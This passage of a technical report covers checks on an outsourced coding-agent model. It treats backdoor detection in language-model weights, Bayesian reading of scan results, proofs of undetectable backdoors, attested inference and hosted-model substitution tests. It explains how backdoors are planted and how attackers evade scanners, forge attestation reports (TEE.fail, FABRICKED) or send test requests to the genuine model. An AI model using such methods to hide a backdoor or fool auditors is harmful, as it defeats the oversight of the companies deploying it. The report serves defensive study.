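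The wider range doesn't need to include the trigger itself, because similar prompts also produce a difference. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and messages about an obsession with some fictional franchise scored almost three. A reviewer who saw both near the top of the list could roughly guess the trigger.

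The researchers tested eight backdoored models of about 7 billion parameters. In all eight, relevant groups of prompts ranked higher than they would by chance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The actual triggers stood out much more, by 7 to 205 standard deviations, but a reviewer wouldn't know the triggers.

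The method is weakest when the trigger is an arbitrary string, such as a password, because it has no related topics that could lead a reviewer to it. Even a clean model produces a ranking, so a person has to decide whether the top results mean anything. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to a trigger among the 518, though they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

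The method may be hard to evade. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At the strongest setting, the telltale group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tried this with only one backdoor, and an attacker might find a better way to evade the method.

For the coding agent, the reviewer should build the prompts from details of the company's own work, such as file paths, product names, recent dates and typical error messages.

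#### Breaking activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature represents, such as a language or a topic. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, applied this technique to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger, which was a certain sequence of tokens. It reports that some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

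Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next, so turning off a suspicious feature may have no effect on the backdoor. Removing some other features did suppress the switch in behavior, and activating certain features could cause it without the trigger. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, so the study is more useful for understanding a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

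*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post, describes an attempt to find a backdoor's trigger by working backwards from the harmful action. The researchers searched for a change in activations that would make the model perform the action, then compared that change with known features to see what concept it resembled. This recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The reviewer must also guess the harmful action first, though "uploads credentials" would be a sensible guess for a coding agent.

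### Trying to remove a backdoor

A company that finds a backdoor may want to repair the model and keep using it. Safety training didn't reliably remove backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper-agent study, and finding traces of a backdoor in the weights doesn't necessarily make it easier to remove. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Several layers did the same job, so no group of four adjacent layers was essential. Of the approaches Khilar tried, only a small edit based on the recovered trigger word removed the backdoor.

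Other researchers have proposed more general repairs. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* removes neurons that the backdoor depends on. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor and using it to remove an unknown one, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms. If either worked reliably, a company could apply it as a precaution without finding the trigger first.

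When a reviewer finds a Lazarus edit, it is safer to discard the checkpoint and have the vendor repeat its fine-tuning from a verified copy of the base model, using data that someone has inspected. Copying the original neurons back from the base would undo that edit, but whoever planted it may have planted other backdoors that the reviewer didn't find. Repeating the fine-tuning on 200,000 bug fixes would cost little compared with the damage a remaining backdoor could do.

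### What each scan requires and has achieved

The company could run most of these scans on the vendor's model. It should start with the comparison against Example-Base 3.0, which takes few resources and uses evidence the company already has, and then try trigger reconstruction. It should scan the 8-bit files as well as the 16-bit copy. The tests below used different models and backdoors, so their detection rates can't be ranked.

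| Scan | Access needed | Cost | Model sizes tested | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 510 text samples, then tests of candidates; no training | 0.27–14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with fixed output; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 in the fixed-output test |
| Five weight measurements, Zeng and colleagues | Weights | Calculations on one block | 8–31 billion for edited models | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
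| Audit by GPT-6 Astra, same study | Weights, and permission to run the model | Up to two hours per model | Same | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103, with no decision on the other 102 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5, same study | Same | Same | Same | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Trigger from fine-tuning changes, Khilar | Weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Under 15 minutes of preparation per base model, then calculations | Up to 0.5 billion | 14 of 14 triggers in the two main models | 0 of 6 after adjustment, 2 of 6 before |
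| Activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, a clean public model and ordinary prompts | A short training run per suspect | 7–9 billion | Better than chance at ranking relevant prompts in 8 of 8 | None, because it gives no verdict |
| Sparse autoencoders, *LLM Forensics* | Weights and a known trigger | Training autoencoders for many layers | 1 and 8 billion | Near-perfect separation of triggered prompts | None for whole models |

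## How much a clean scan is worth

The company's scans of the vendor's model might all come back clean. How much that should reassure the company depends on the scanner's published detection rate, how common backdoored models are, and whether the scanner can detect the kind of backdoor the model might have.

### From a detection rate to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is simplest when written with odds:

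`odds after the scan = odds before × P(result if backdoored) / P(result if clean)`

The detector for Lazarus edits flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. Assume that these rates hold for every kind of backdoor, and that one model in 1,000 has one. The detector would then sort a million models like this:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 914 | 96,903 | 97,817 |
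| Not flagged | 86 | 902,097 | 902,183 |

Only about 0.9% of the flagged models have a backdoor, because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones. Among the models that pass, about 1 in 10,500 has one. Both results are still useful evidence, since a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 9.4 and a clean result divides them by 10.5. For a flag to be right half the time, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. To be confident of a rate that low, a tester would have to scan more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

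Bulut (2026), *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used 320 clean models, a large number for this field. A script lists the tokens that fine-tuning affected most, and a language model compares the list with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change. This method flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of the 320 clean ones. At the same assumed rate of 1 backdoored model in 1,000, a flag would be right almost 4% of the time. A model that passed would still have about a 1 in 6,600 chance of being backdoored, which is worse than the Lazarus detector's figure because this method missed more backdoors.

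These calculations are uncertain because they rely on small samples. The Lazarus detector missed 3 of 35 edited models, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 23%. At that rate, a clean result would leave a chance of about 1 in 3,900 that the model had been edited.

An inconclusive verdict is evidence too. GPT-6 Astra reached no decision on 27% of the edited models it audited and 99% of the clean ones, so "no decision" lowers the odds of an edit by a factor of about 3.6. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", but only one of the five backdoored ones. On those figures, a "suspicious" label would be evidence that a model is clean. However, the researchers had refined the scanner on the same models, so the figures don't show how accurate it is in general.

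### An assumed base rate and a blind spot

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. No survey has measured how common backdoors are, and Matsuoka warns against estimating this from laboratory demonstrations. A company could reasonably assume a higher rate for a model from an anonymous uploader than for one from an established developer.

The calculation also assumed that the detector can detect every kind of backdoor, although it reads only a model's last block. Other scanners also miss some backdoors. Trigger reconstruction, for example, would have had little evidence to use in the Harry Potter model, because only one of the 512 texts that Haselhorst and colleagues sampled from it was related to the backdoor.

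Suppose half of all backdoors are of a kind the scan cannot detect, so it flags models with them only as often as it flags clean models. Of the 1,000 backdoored models in the table, the scan would miss 43 of the 500 with detectable backdoors and about 452 of the 500 with undetectable ones. A model that passed the scan would then have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being backdoored. Even a scanner that caught every detectable backdoor would lower that chance only to 1 in 2,000.

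| Assumed share backdoored | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored | Chance after a clean result | Chance after a clean result if the scan cannot see half of backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 1 in 96 | 1 in 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 1 in 1,040 | 1 in 180 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 18,000 |

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

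Cryptographers have proved that undetectable backdoors are possible, at least in some models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount.

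A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if every efficient test flags backdoored and clean models at almost the same rate. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. For an undetectable backdoor, the fraction in Bayes' rule is practically 1, so the result of an efficient scan barely changes the odds.

Their most general proof covers any classifier, but only against reviewers who can only send it inputs and see the outputs. The trainer adds a check to the model that overrides the normal answer when the input contains a hidden, valid digital signature. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such a signature, so nobody else can efficiently find an input on which the doctored model and the original differ. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible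 to reverse). A reviewer who read the weights might still notice the added check, because this construction does nothing to hide it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result that holds even when reviewers have all the weights and the training data. It covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect the tampering in one type of network, a reviewer would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In a second type, the reviewer would have to find a faint pattern in noise, a task called sparse PCA. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists for either.

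#### Backdoors that unlimited computing power cannot detect

A reviewer with unlimited computing power could get around those assumptions. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, close that gap for some networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix A that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The trainer picks a secret list z, made up of +1s and −1s, and draws the matrix so that A × z is almost zero. Adding z to any input x then has almost no effect on the output:

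`A × (x + z) = A × x + A × z ≈ A × x`

Random matrices that haven't been tampered with also have lists like z, but nobody can find them efficiently. A reviewer with unlimited computing power could find one, but that wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

The proof limits the gap between any test's detection rate and its false-positive rate to roughly √(m/n), so it is strong only when *m* is far smaller than *n*. In the researchers' demonstration on small pictures of clothing, *m* was 256 and *n* was 784, which gives a limit of about 0.57, so the proof guarantees little at that size. This backdoor also makes a model treat two different inputs as alike, which could fool an image-matching system, but it doesn't make a model run an attacker's command, as the backdoors that threaten an agent do.

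### How far the proofs reach language models

None of these results shows a practical way to hide a backdoor in a large language model from a reviewer who has its weights. The strongest proofs require a fixed random first layer, which such models don't normally have. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, other researchers have extended the theory to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, but this way of scrambling programs remains far from practical. In that work, even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits.

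In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor trained image classifiers, which are closer to models in use. Some are Vision Transformers, which share their basic design with language models. The attack adds a faint pattern to some of the weights and covers it with random noise. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from the same model with only noise added. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. But the attack lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a reviewer with the original weights could see that somebody had added noise and ask why.

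The proof about reviewers who can only send inputs is a bigger concern for agents. Choosing each token from a fixed list is a form of classification, so a similar signature check could plausibly work in a language model. If so, a customer of a hosted model could not rule out such a backdoor by testing the model, however many prompts they tried.

Attackers who can only poison training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule for recognizing triggers enters training only through the labels on the examples. The backdoor works only if the model learns that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could therefore learn it by repeating the training, and a rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender could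 train a model to learn a simple secret rule, but neither could do so with a cryptographically hard one.

Kaneko's result is about working out a backdoor's trigger rule from known triggered examples, and the company has none for the vendor's model. The result doesn't cover discovering that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or design the training inputs around a secret key.

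### Attackers who know the scanner

Researchers usually measure detection rates on backdoors not designed to evade the scanner. An attacker who can run the scanner privately could make several versions of a backdoored model and release one that passes. At the published detection rate of 91.4%, each version would have an 8.6% chance of passing. If those chances were independent, the attacker would need about 12 attempts on average, and 26 would give a 90% chance of success. The customer would see only the version that passed, so the published rate would not apply to it.

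Attackers can also train a model against the scanner, as Khilar did. Keeping the company's test prompts and thresholds secret makes it harder for attackers to test a model in advance, but it wouldn't have stopped Khilar's attack, which needed only the scanner's formula and the public base model.

Khilar also tried several rules for choosing which layers to read. One rule skipped layers that had changed less than they do in clean models. An attacker could get past it by training those layers on harmless data until the changes looked normal. Khilar concluded that the suspect model's weights should have as little influence as possible on where a scanner looks, because the attacker controls those weights.

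### Small models and planted backdoors

By the standard in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a meaningful test assumes nothing about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. That is hard to achieve when the same researchers build the scanner and plant the backdoors. Bulut designed the summary page while studying one backdoor, which made generated code send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid". The method did worse on most of the others:

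| Backdoor | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Sends requests to a ".invalid" address | 40 of 47 |
| Sends requests to a ".localhost" address | 14 of 16 |
| Sends requests to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Adds an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Sends requests to a ".invalid" address, planted in an adapter | 0 of 48 |

An attacker would naturally choose something from the lower half of the table. Most of these models also had only 270 million parameters. In a small follow-up with 1-billion-parameter models, the method flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, so larger models are not always harder to scan.

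Other scanners have worked poorly when the model changed. The detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) was 100% accurate on adapters for three small models. According to Khilar, it needs 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per base model for calibration, and a customer has no such collection of real attacks. The weight scan in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but close to chance at 7 billion, where the random start of training affected the measurements more than the poisoning did. Even at 1.5 billion, a threshold set for one size of adapter flagged every clean adapter of a larger size and missed every poisoned one of a smaller size. The attack was also easier at 7 billion parameters, needing about 15 poisoned examples instead of 25.

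TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, reached a similar conclusion. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), found that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures" (quoted in Khilar).

### What several scans add

An imperfect scan can still stop attackers who use known methods, and trying to evade it can damage the backdoor, as Haselhorst and colleagues found when they tried to hide their Harry Potter backdoor. But the damage is unpredictable. Filling the layers that Khilar's method reads with changes copied from a real clean model destroyed the backdoor in four of eight cases, while filling them with random noise of the same size did no damage. The attacker also can't alter a file after delivering it, so the company can keep its copy and scan it again with tools that didn't exist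 when the attacker made it.

Running several scans helps most if they are independent, meaning that among backdoored models, a miss by one scan doesn't make a miss by another more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among clean models. The company could then multiply the scans' fractions in Bayes' rule. Clean results from two independent scans with the Lazarus detector's error rates and no blind spots would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110,000.

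This calculation is wrong if the two scans share a blind spot. If the same half of all backdoors is undetectable to both, the second scan misses 49% of all backdoored models but 83% of those the first scan missed, because most of those have backdoors that neither scan can detect. The next table again starts from 1 in 1,000 and assumes that the first scan cannot detect half of all backdoors.

| Second scan | Chance of a backdoor after two clean results |
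|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer as the first | 1 in 1,800 |
| Makes separate errors but has the same blind spot | 1 in 2,000 |
| Sees only the backdoors that the first cannot | 1 in 10,500 |
| Sees every kind | 1 in 19,000 |

Two scans are unlikely to be independent if they read the same layers, were trained on the same planted backdoors or compare the suspect model with the same doctored base model. An unusual but legitimate training method could also cause false alarms in both. If the company rejects any model that either scan flags, two independent scans with these error rates would reject 18.5% of clean models.

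The best evidence comes from running both scans on the same models and counting the backdoors that both miss. Lelle combined the weight scan with a test that puts various phrases in front of prompts and measures how the answers change. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, this test caught 83–87% of poisoned adapters for models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the weight scan caught the rest. At 7 billion parameters, the weight scan was too weak to add much.

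Bulut's second scan runs the original and fine-tuned models on six tasks and compares which tokens they favour. It caught 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The weight scan caught none, so adding it would not have improved the result. The company should therefore check the coding agent with both a comparison of weights and a test that runs the model, rather than two similar weight scans.

### What training records add

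Trusted training records can rule out tampering that no scan would detect. If they prove that the vendor ran the declared procedure on the declared data, they also rule out a later edit to a few neurons, however well hidden. If the records ruled out nine-tenths of both the detectable and the undetectable possible backdoors, they would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000 before any scan. A clean result from the half-blind scan would then lower it to about 1 in 18,000.

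The records also have to cover the random numbers, because those are all the trainer tampers with in Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger proof. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. The company could easily supply them by choosing the starting value for the vendor's random-number generator after the vendor has committed to its data and code.

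Somebody still has to inspect the 200,000 bug fixes, and the vendor's records don't cover the training of Example-Base 3.0. Unless the base model's developer provides its own data and records, the company has to rely on scans to find any backdoor that was already in the base model.

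## Confirming that the vetted model is the one running

The vendor's fifth claim is that the model on its servers is the one the company examined. The company can check this with hashes when the files are on its own disk, but the agent's replies arrive over a network connection. The connection's certificate shows that the replies come from the vendor's server, and a software identity such as SPIFFE's shows which program sent them, but neither shows which weights produced them.

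A vendor could have ordinary commercial reasons for running a model other than the one vetted. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a host can save money with a smaller or more compressed model, and that a busy host may send requests to another version. An intruder could also install a backdoored checkpoint. The vendor's logs wouldn't be enough to confirm which model ran, because whoever replaced the model may also control the software that writes the logs.

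The company could avoid the problem by running the vetted files itself and checking their hashes just before loading them. It would need a licence and enough hardware to run a large model. If the vendor hosts the model, the company needs evidence from the vendor's machine that the vendor can't easily fake.

### The roles in remote attestation

Remote attestation gets this evidence from the hardware. The IETF describes the general design in RFC 9334, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies it to AI agents. The last column shows how the RFC's terms fit the coding agent.

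| Term | Meaning | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine that produces evidence about its own state | The vendor's server |
| Verifier | The party that checks the evidence | A program that the company runs, or an independent service |
| Relying party | The party that acts on the result | The company's authorization server |
| Endorsement | A manufacturer's statement that vouches for the hardware | Certificates from the makers of the processor and the GPU (graphics processor) |
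| Reference value | The hash that the verifier expects | Published hashes for the firmware and software, and the company's own hash of the vetted weights |

The vendor should not run the verifier, because the company would then be relying on the vendor's word again. The company should also compute its own reference value for the weights from the 8-bit files it scanned.

### An attested session, step by step

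A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. On servers this is usually a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. A confidential GPU extends this protection to the chip that does most of a model's calculations.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, combined an AMD confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in a system called Omega. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the GPU proves its identity. For the coding agent, a similar design would work like this:

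1. **Hardware key.** NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to create a second key, which signs its reports. The AMD processor has its own signing key.
2. **Software measurement.** The processor hashes the first program that loads in the confidential virtual machine. Each program then hashes the next one before starting it, up to the one that runs the model.
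3. **GPU check.** Software in the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU, with hashes of its firmware and settings. It checks the GPU's certificates against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values.
4. **Hash of the weights.** The measured software hashes the 8-bit weight files and any adapters before it uses them. The chip makers' own measurements don't include the weights.
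5. **Signed report.** The company sends a nonce, which is a random number that it uses only once. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor then signs a report that covers the software measurement, the nonce and the hashes of the GPU's report, the public key and the weights.
6. **Verification.** The company's verifier checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares every hash with its reference value.
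7. **Release.** If everything matches, the authorization server accepts the public key and issues access tokens that work only with the matching private key.

Omega differs slightly in the last three steps. Its first report leaves out the weights. After checking that report, the user establishes an encryption key with the virtual machine and sends tasks through the encrypted channel. A later report includes hashes of the weights, the user's input and the result. A company planning to grant write access should see the weights' hash before it issues any token.

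Each value in the report protects against a different deception:

| What happens on the vendor's side | What no longer matches |
|---|---|
| Someone loads a backdoored checkpoint | The hash of the weights |
| Someone alters the loading program so that it gives a false hash | The software measurement |
| The vendor sends last month's report | The nonce |
| A different machine answers the company's requests | The public key |

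Sokolov tested the checks for a swapped model and an old report, and both worked. But the experiment used a software imitation of a security chip and a made-up value in place of a real model's hash.

Bodea and colleagues used an automated proof tool to check Omega's protocol. They proved that any result a user accepts came from a genuine Omega system, as long as the hardware's own attestation works.

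#### Tying the agent's key to the weights

The release step ties the agent's identity to the vetted weights, which ordinary software identities don't do. When the agent fixed a bug for Dana, it signed the request with a private key. Suppose this key exists only in the protected memory of the machine that passed the checks. An intruder who wants to install other weights has to restart the model program, which then creates a new key. The company's server doesn't recognize the new key and requires another report, which contains the wrong hash.

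Measuring the software confirms which model is running only if that software cannot load new weights without hashing them, so somebody has to read its code. A software hash is useless as a reference value if nobody outside the vendor knows what the software does. Cai and colleagues conclude that the programs running the model need to be open source.

The harness also has to run inside the protected machine. If it runs elsewhere and only sends questions to the protected model, the harness holds the key and could send the same questions to any other model without the company noticing.

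Engineers are still working on how to tie an attestation report to a connection. Sardar (2026) reported at an IETF event in July that three draft designs had a known flaw. All three exchange the report while the two computers are still setting up their encrypted connection.

#### What attestation costs

Omega took 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Each input and output added about 0.2 seconds. The system can store and reuse most of these results, so the longest delays occur mainly at startup. The prototype ran a model with 8 billion parameters. If attestation time grows in proportion to model size, attesting a model as large as Composer 2 would take about 34 minutes, although several processors could share the hashing.

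Running the model in protected mode slows a busy server only slightly. Bodea and colleagues measured a drop of less than 3% in tokens per second. Cai and colleagues found a similar drop with 64 simultaneous requests, but 15% with only one. Both groups used a single GPU and small models. The whole Omega system took 36% longer per step than agents in ordinary containers, and 7% longer than agents in ordinary virtual machines.

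These figures may be slightly too low because the prototype lacked two of Omega's protections, the chain of measurements at startup and the hardware barrier that keeps agents out of the platform's own memory. The researchers estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03%.

Outsiders also can't fully check NVIDIA's part of the system, because most of it is secret. Gu and colleagues found that it encrypts the contents of commands to the GPU but leaves some information about their order readable and changeable, so a malicious host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. They reported this to NVIDIA.

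Genuine hardware can fail the checks too. NVIDIA warns that some of its GPUs fail attestation with certain driver versions after a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory. A failed check is a reason to withhold access and ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the vendor cheated.

### What the measurements leave out

A vendor can truthfully advertise an attested agent even if its attestation report doesn't cover the model. Many systems measure only the startup software because, as Sokolov notes, including the model takes extra engineering work.

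*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with a narrower purpose than Omega's. The system proves that a particular safety filter checked an agent's reply. The developer's agent stays private, and the underlying model, GPT-5.1, runs on another company's servers.

| Part of the agent | Omega | Jin and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
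| Weights and adapters | Measured | Not measured |
| Agent's code and standing instructions | Measured | Not measured |
| Safety filter or rules for the agent's actions | Measured | Measured |
| User's input and the agent's reply | Measured | Measured |

Jin and colleagues detected every change they made to the filter, the report or the reply, though the system made replies and safety checks about a third slower on average. They warn against treating a valid proof as evidence that an agent is safe. One of the filters they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can practise getting past it because its code is public.

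Measurements taken at startup can't cover what the agent reads later, such as web pages, tool results and messages from other agents. Omega limits the damage these can cause by checking each tool call against rules outside the agent's control. It also keeps the agent's long-term memory in an encrypted log that reveals tampering.

Bodea and colleagues list attestation as Omega's defence against backdoors in models. Attestation can stop a host from replacing a clean model with a backdoored one. It won't reveal a backdoor that the scans missed in the vetted model, because the hash will still match and the report will be valid.

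### TEE.fail and forged reports

Attestation depends on the processor's keys staying secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first published in October 2025, that extracts secret keys from the latest server processors by monitoring the traffic between processor and memory.

The processors encrypt this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. When Intel's software signs something, it looks up numbers in a table, and secret values determine which ones. The researchers learned what each table entry looked like when encrypted, observed which entries the software used, and worked out the signing key from a single signature.

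The attacker has to open the server and place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand equipment, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the operating system to route the data they want through that module.

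The attack affects all three makers of the hardware, though in different ways.

| Maker | What the researchers did | The maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Extracted a key from a machine that Intel's system listed as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign any attestation report | Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are outside what its protection covers |
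| AMD | Extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a newer feature meant to hide encrypted memory | AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason and plans no fix |
| NVIDIA | Used a GPU report from another computer as their own, while running the work without protection | NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* |

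The researchers could forge the processor's report, which is supposed to show that NVIDIA's GPU belongs to the same machine, so they didn't need to break the GPU.

Intel and AMD expect the data centre to guard the hardware, which is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about hackers. But a vendor that owns its servers has the access this attack requires. With Intel processors, it could forge a report containing the vetted model's hash while running any other model. With AMD processors, it might be able to copy the agent's private key out of the protected machine and use it elsewhere.

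The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so the attack will remain possible for years.

#### Changes since October 2025

According to Chuang and colleagues, services that rely on attestation have started to check where the hardware is. Some confirm that a machine is in a known cloud data centre. Others are introducing a stricter rule and will accept only specific processors they know are in a secure place.

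The company could apply the same rule by requiring the vendor to rent protected machines from an independent cloud provider and to list those machines' processors. Someone at the vendor would then need help from inside the data centre to carry out the TEE.fail attack.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a newer attack that lets whoever controls a server's firmware and host software forge AMD attestation reports without touching the hardware. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and the attack became public in April 2026. The company therefore also has to trust the cloud provider's staff and security, and should reject reports from machines with outdated firmware.

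AMD does sometimes fix problems it considers out of scope. In December 2025, it released updates against a different attack that requires physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

### Testing a hosted model through its answers

Many hosts offer no attestation, so researchers have tried to detect a substituted model by sending it questions. These tests resemble the black-box tests of ancestry, but they check whether a host is running one exact model. Cai and colleagues tried several methods, mostly on the hard case in which a host replaces a model with a compressed version of it.

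| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognize the model's writing | 49–52% correct, where guessing would give 50% |
| Ask the model what it is | It usually named its family and developer, but gave its size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time |
| Compare scores on a public exam | 78.2% for Llama 3 70B and 77.8% for its 8-bit version |
| Compare replies word for word with a local copy's | Replies from hosting services never matched exactly in 100 queries, even with random choice switched off |
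| Compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each token | The most sensitive method, though the numbers also vary with hardware and software |

The classifier does much better when the models differ more. In earlier research, it identified models from different developers about 98% of the time. Asking the model is unreliable even for telling developers apart, because a host can put a false identity in the standing instructions.

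Token probabilities are the best option for the coding agent, because the company can compute the same probabilities with its own copy of the weights. But the host has to provide them, and in March 2025, four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not.

#### Mixing two models

A host can make a substitution much harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues demonstrated this with a test that compares two collections of replies, one from the host and one from a trusted copy. Two replies count as similar if they have the same tokens in the same positions. The test then calculates:

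`difference = similarity within the host's replies + similarity within the trusted replies − 2 × similarity between the two collections`

If both collections come from the same model, the difference between them should be close to zero. To check whether it is too large to be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the two collections together, splits them at random, and recalculates the difference.

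When the host uses the substitute for a share *q* of its replies, the expected difference shrinks with the square of that share:

`difference when mixed = q² × difference when fully substituted`

In the experiments, the test detected full substitution reasonably well for the larger models, but seldom for the smaller ones. When one reply in five comes from the substitute, only 4% of the original difference remains, and the test performed no better than chance in the experiments with that mix.

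#### Recognizing the test

A host might also compare each request with known exams and with questions such as "Who developed you?", and send anything that looks like a test to the genuine model. The tester would then see only the genuine model's answers, while ordinary customers received answers from a cheaper model.

The company can make this harder by saving a random sample of the agent's real requests and replies, then using its copy of the weights to calculate how likely each reply was. The host can't tell which requests the company will check later. The company would need the full text that the model received, including the harness's instructions, and would have to allow for normal variation between machines.

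Even this works poorly against an attacker who needs to run the wrong model only occasionally. If one request in 10,000 goes to a different model, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one of them. A backdoored checkpoint is even harder to notice, because it behaves almost exactly like the vetted model until its trigger appears. Most of these tests were designed to catch hosts that cut costs, and they give little protection against sabotage.

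#### Hidden marks in reasoning summaries

Some hosted models show a short summary of their reasoning next to the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, proposed hiding a mark in these summaries. Their system, SUMMARK, works as follows:

1. An independent auditor secretly assigns each model about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary.
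2. The auditor trains a small adapter for each model, which makes its summaries use the assigned tokens more often.
3. The host switches on the adapter only while the model writes a summary, so the answer stays the same.
4. The auditor counts the assigned tokens in a summary and compares the count with what is normal for the model that the host claims to be running.

The comparison gives a z value, as in Khilar's scan. Suppose the genuine model's summaries of a certain length contain an average of 110 of its assigned tokens, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with only 70 would score −5, and the auditor would conclude that a different model probably wrote it.

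SUMMARK detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine summaries. The models tested had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so its accuracy on the much larger models behind commercial agents is unknown.

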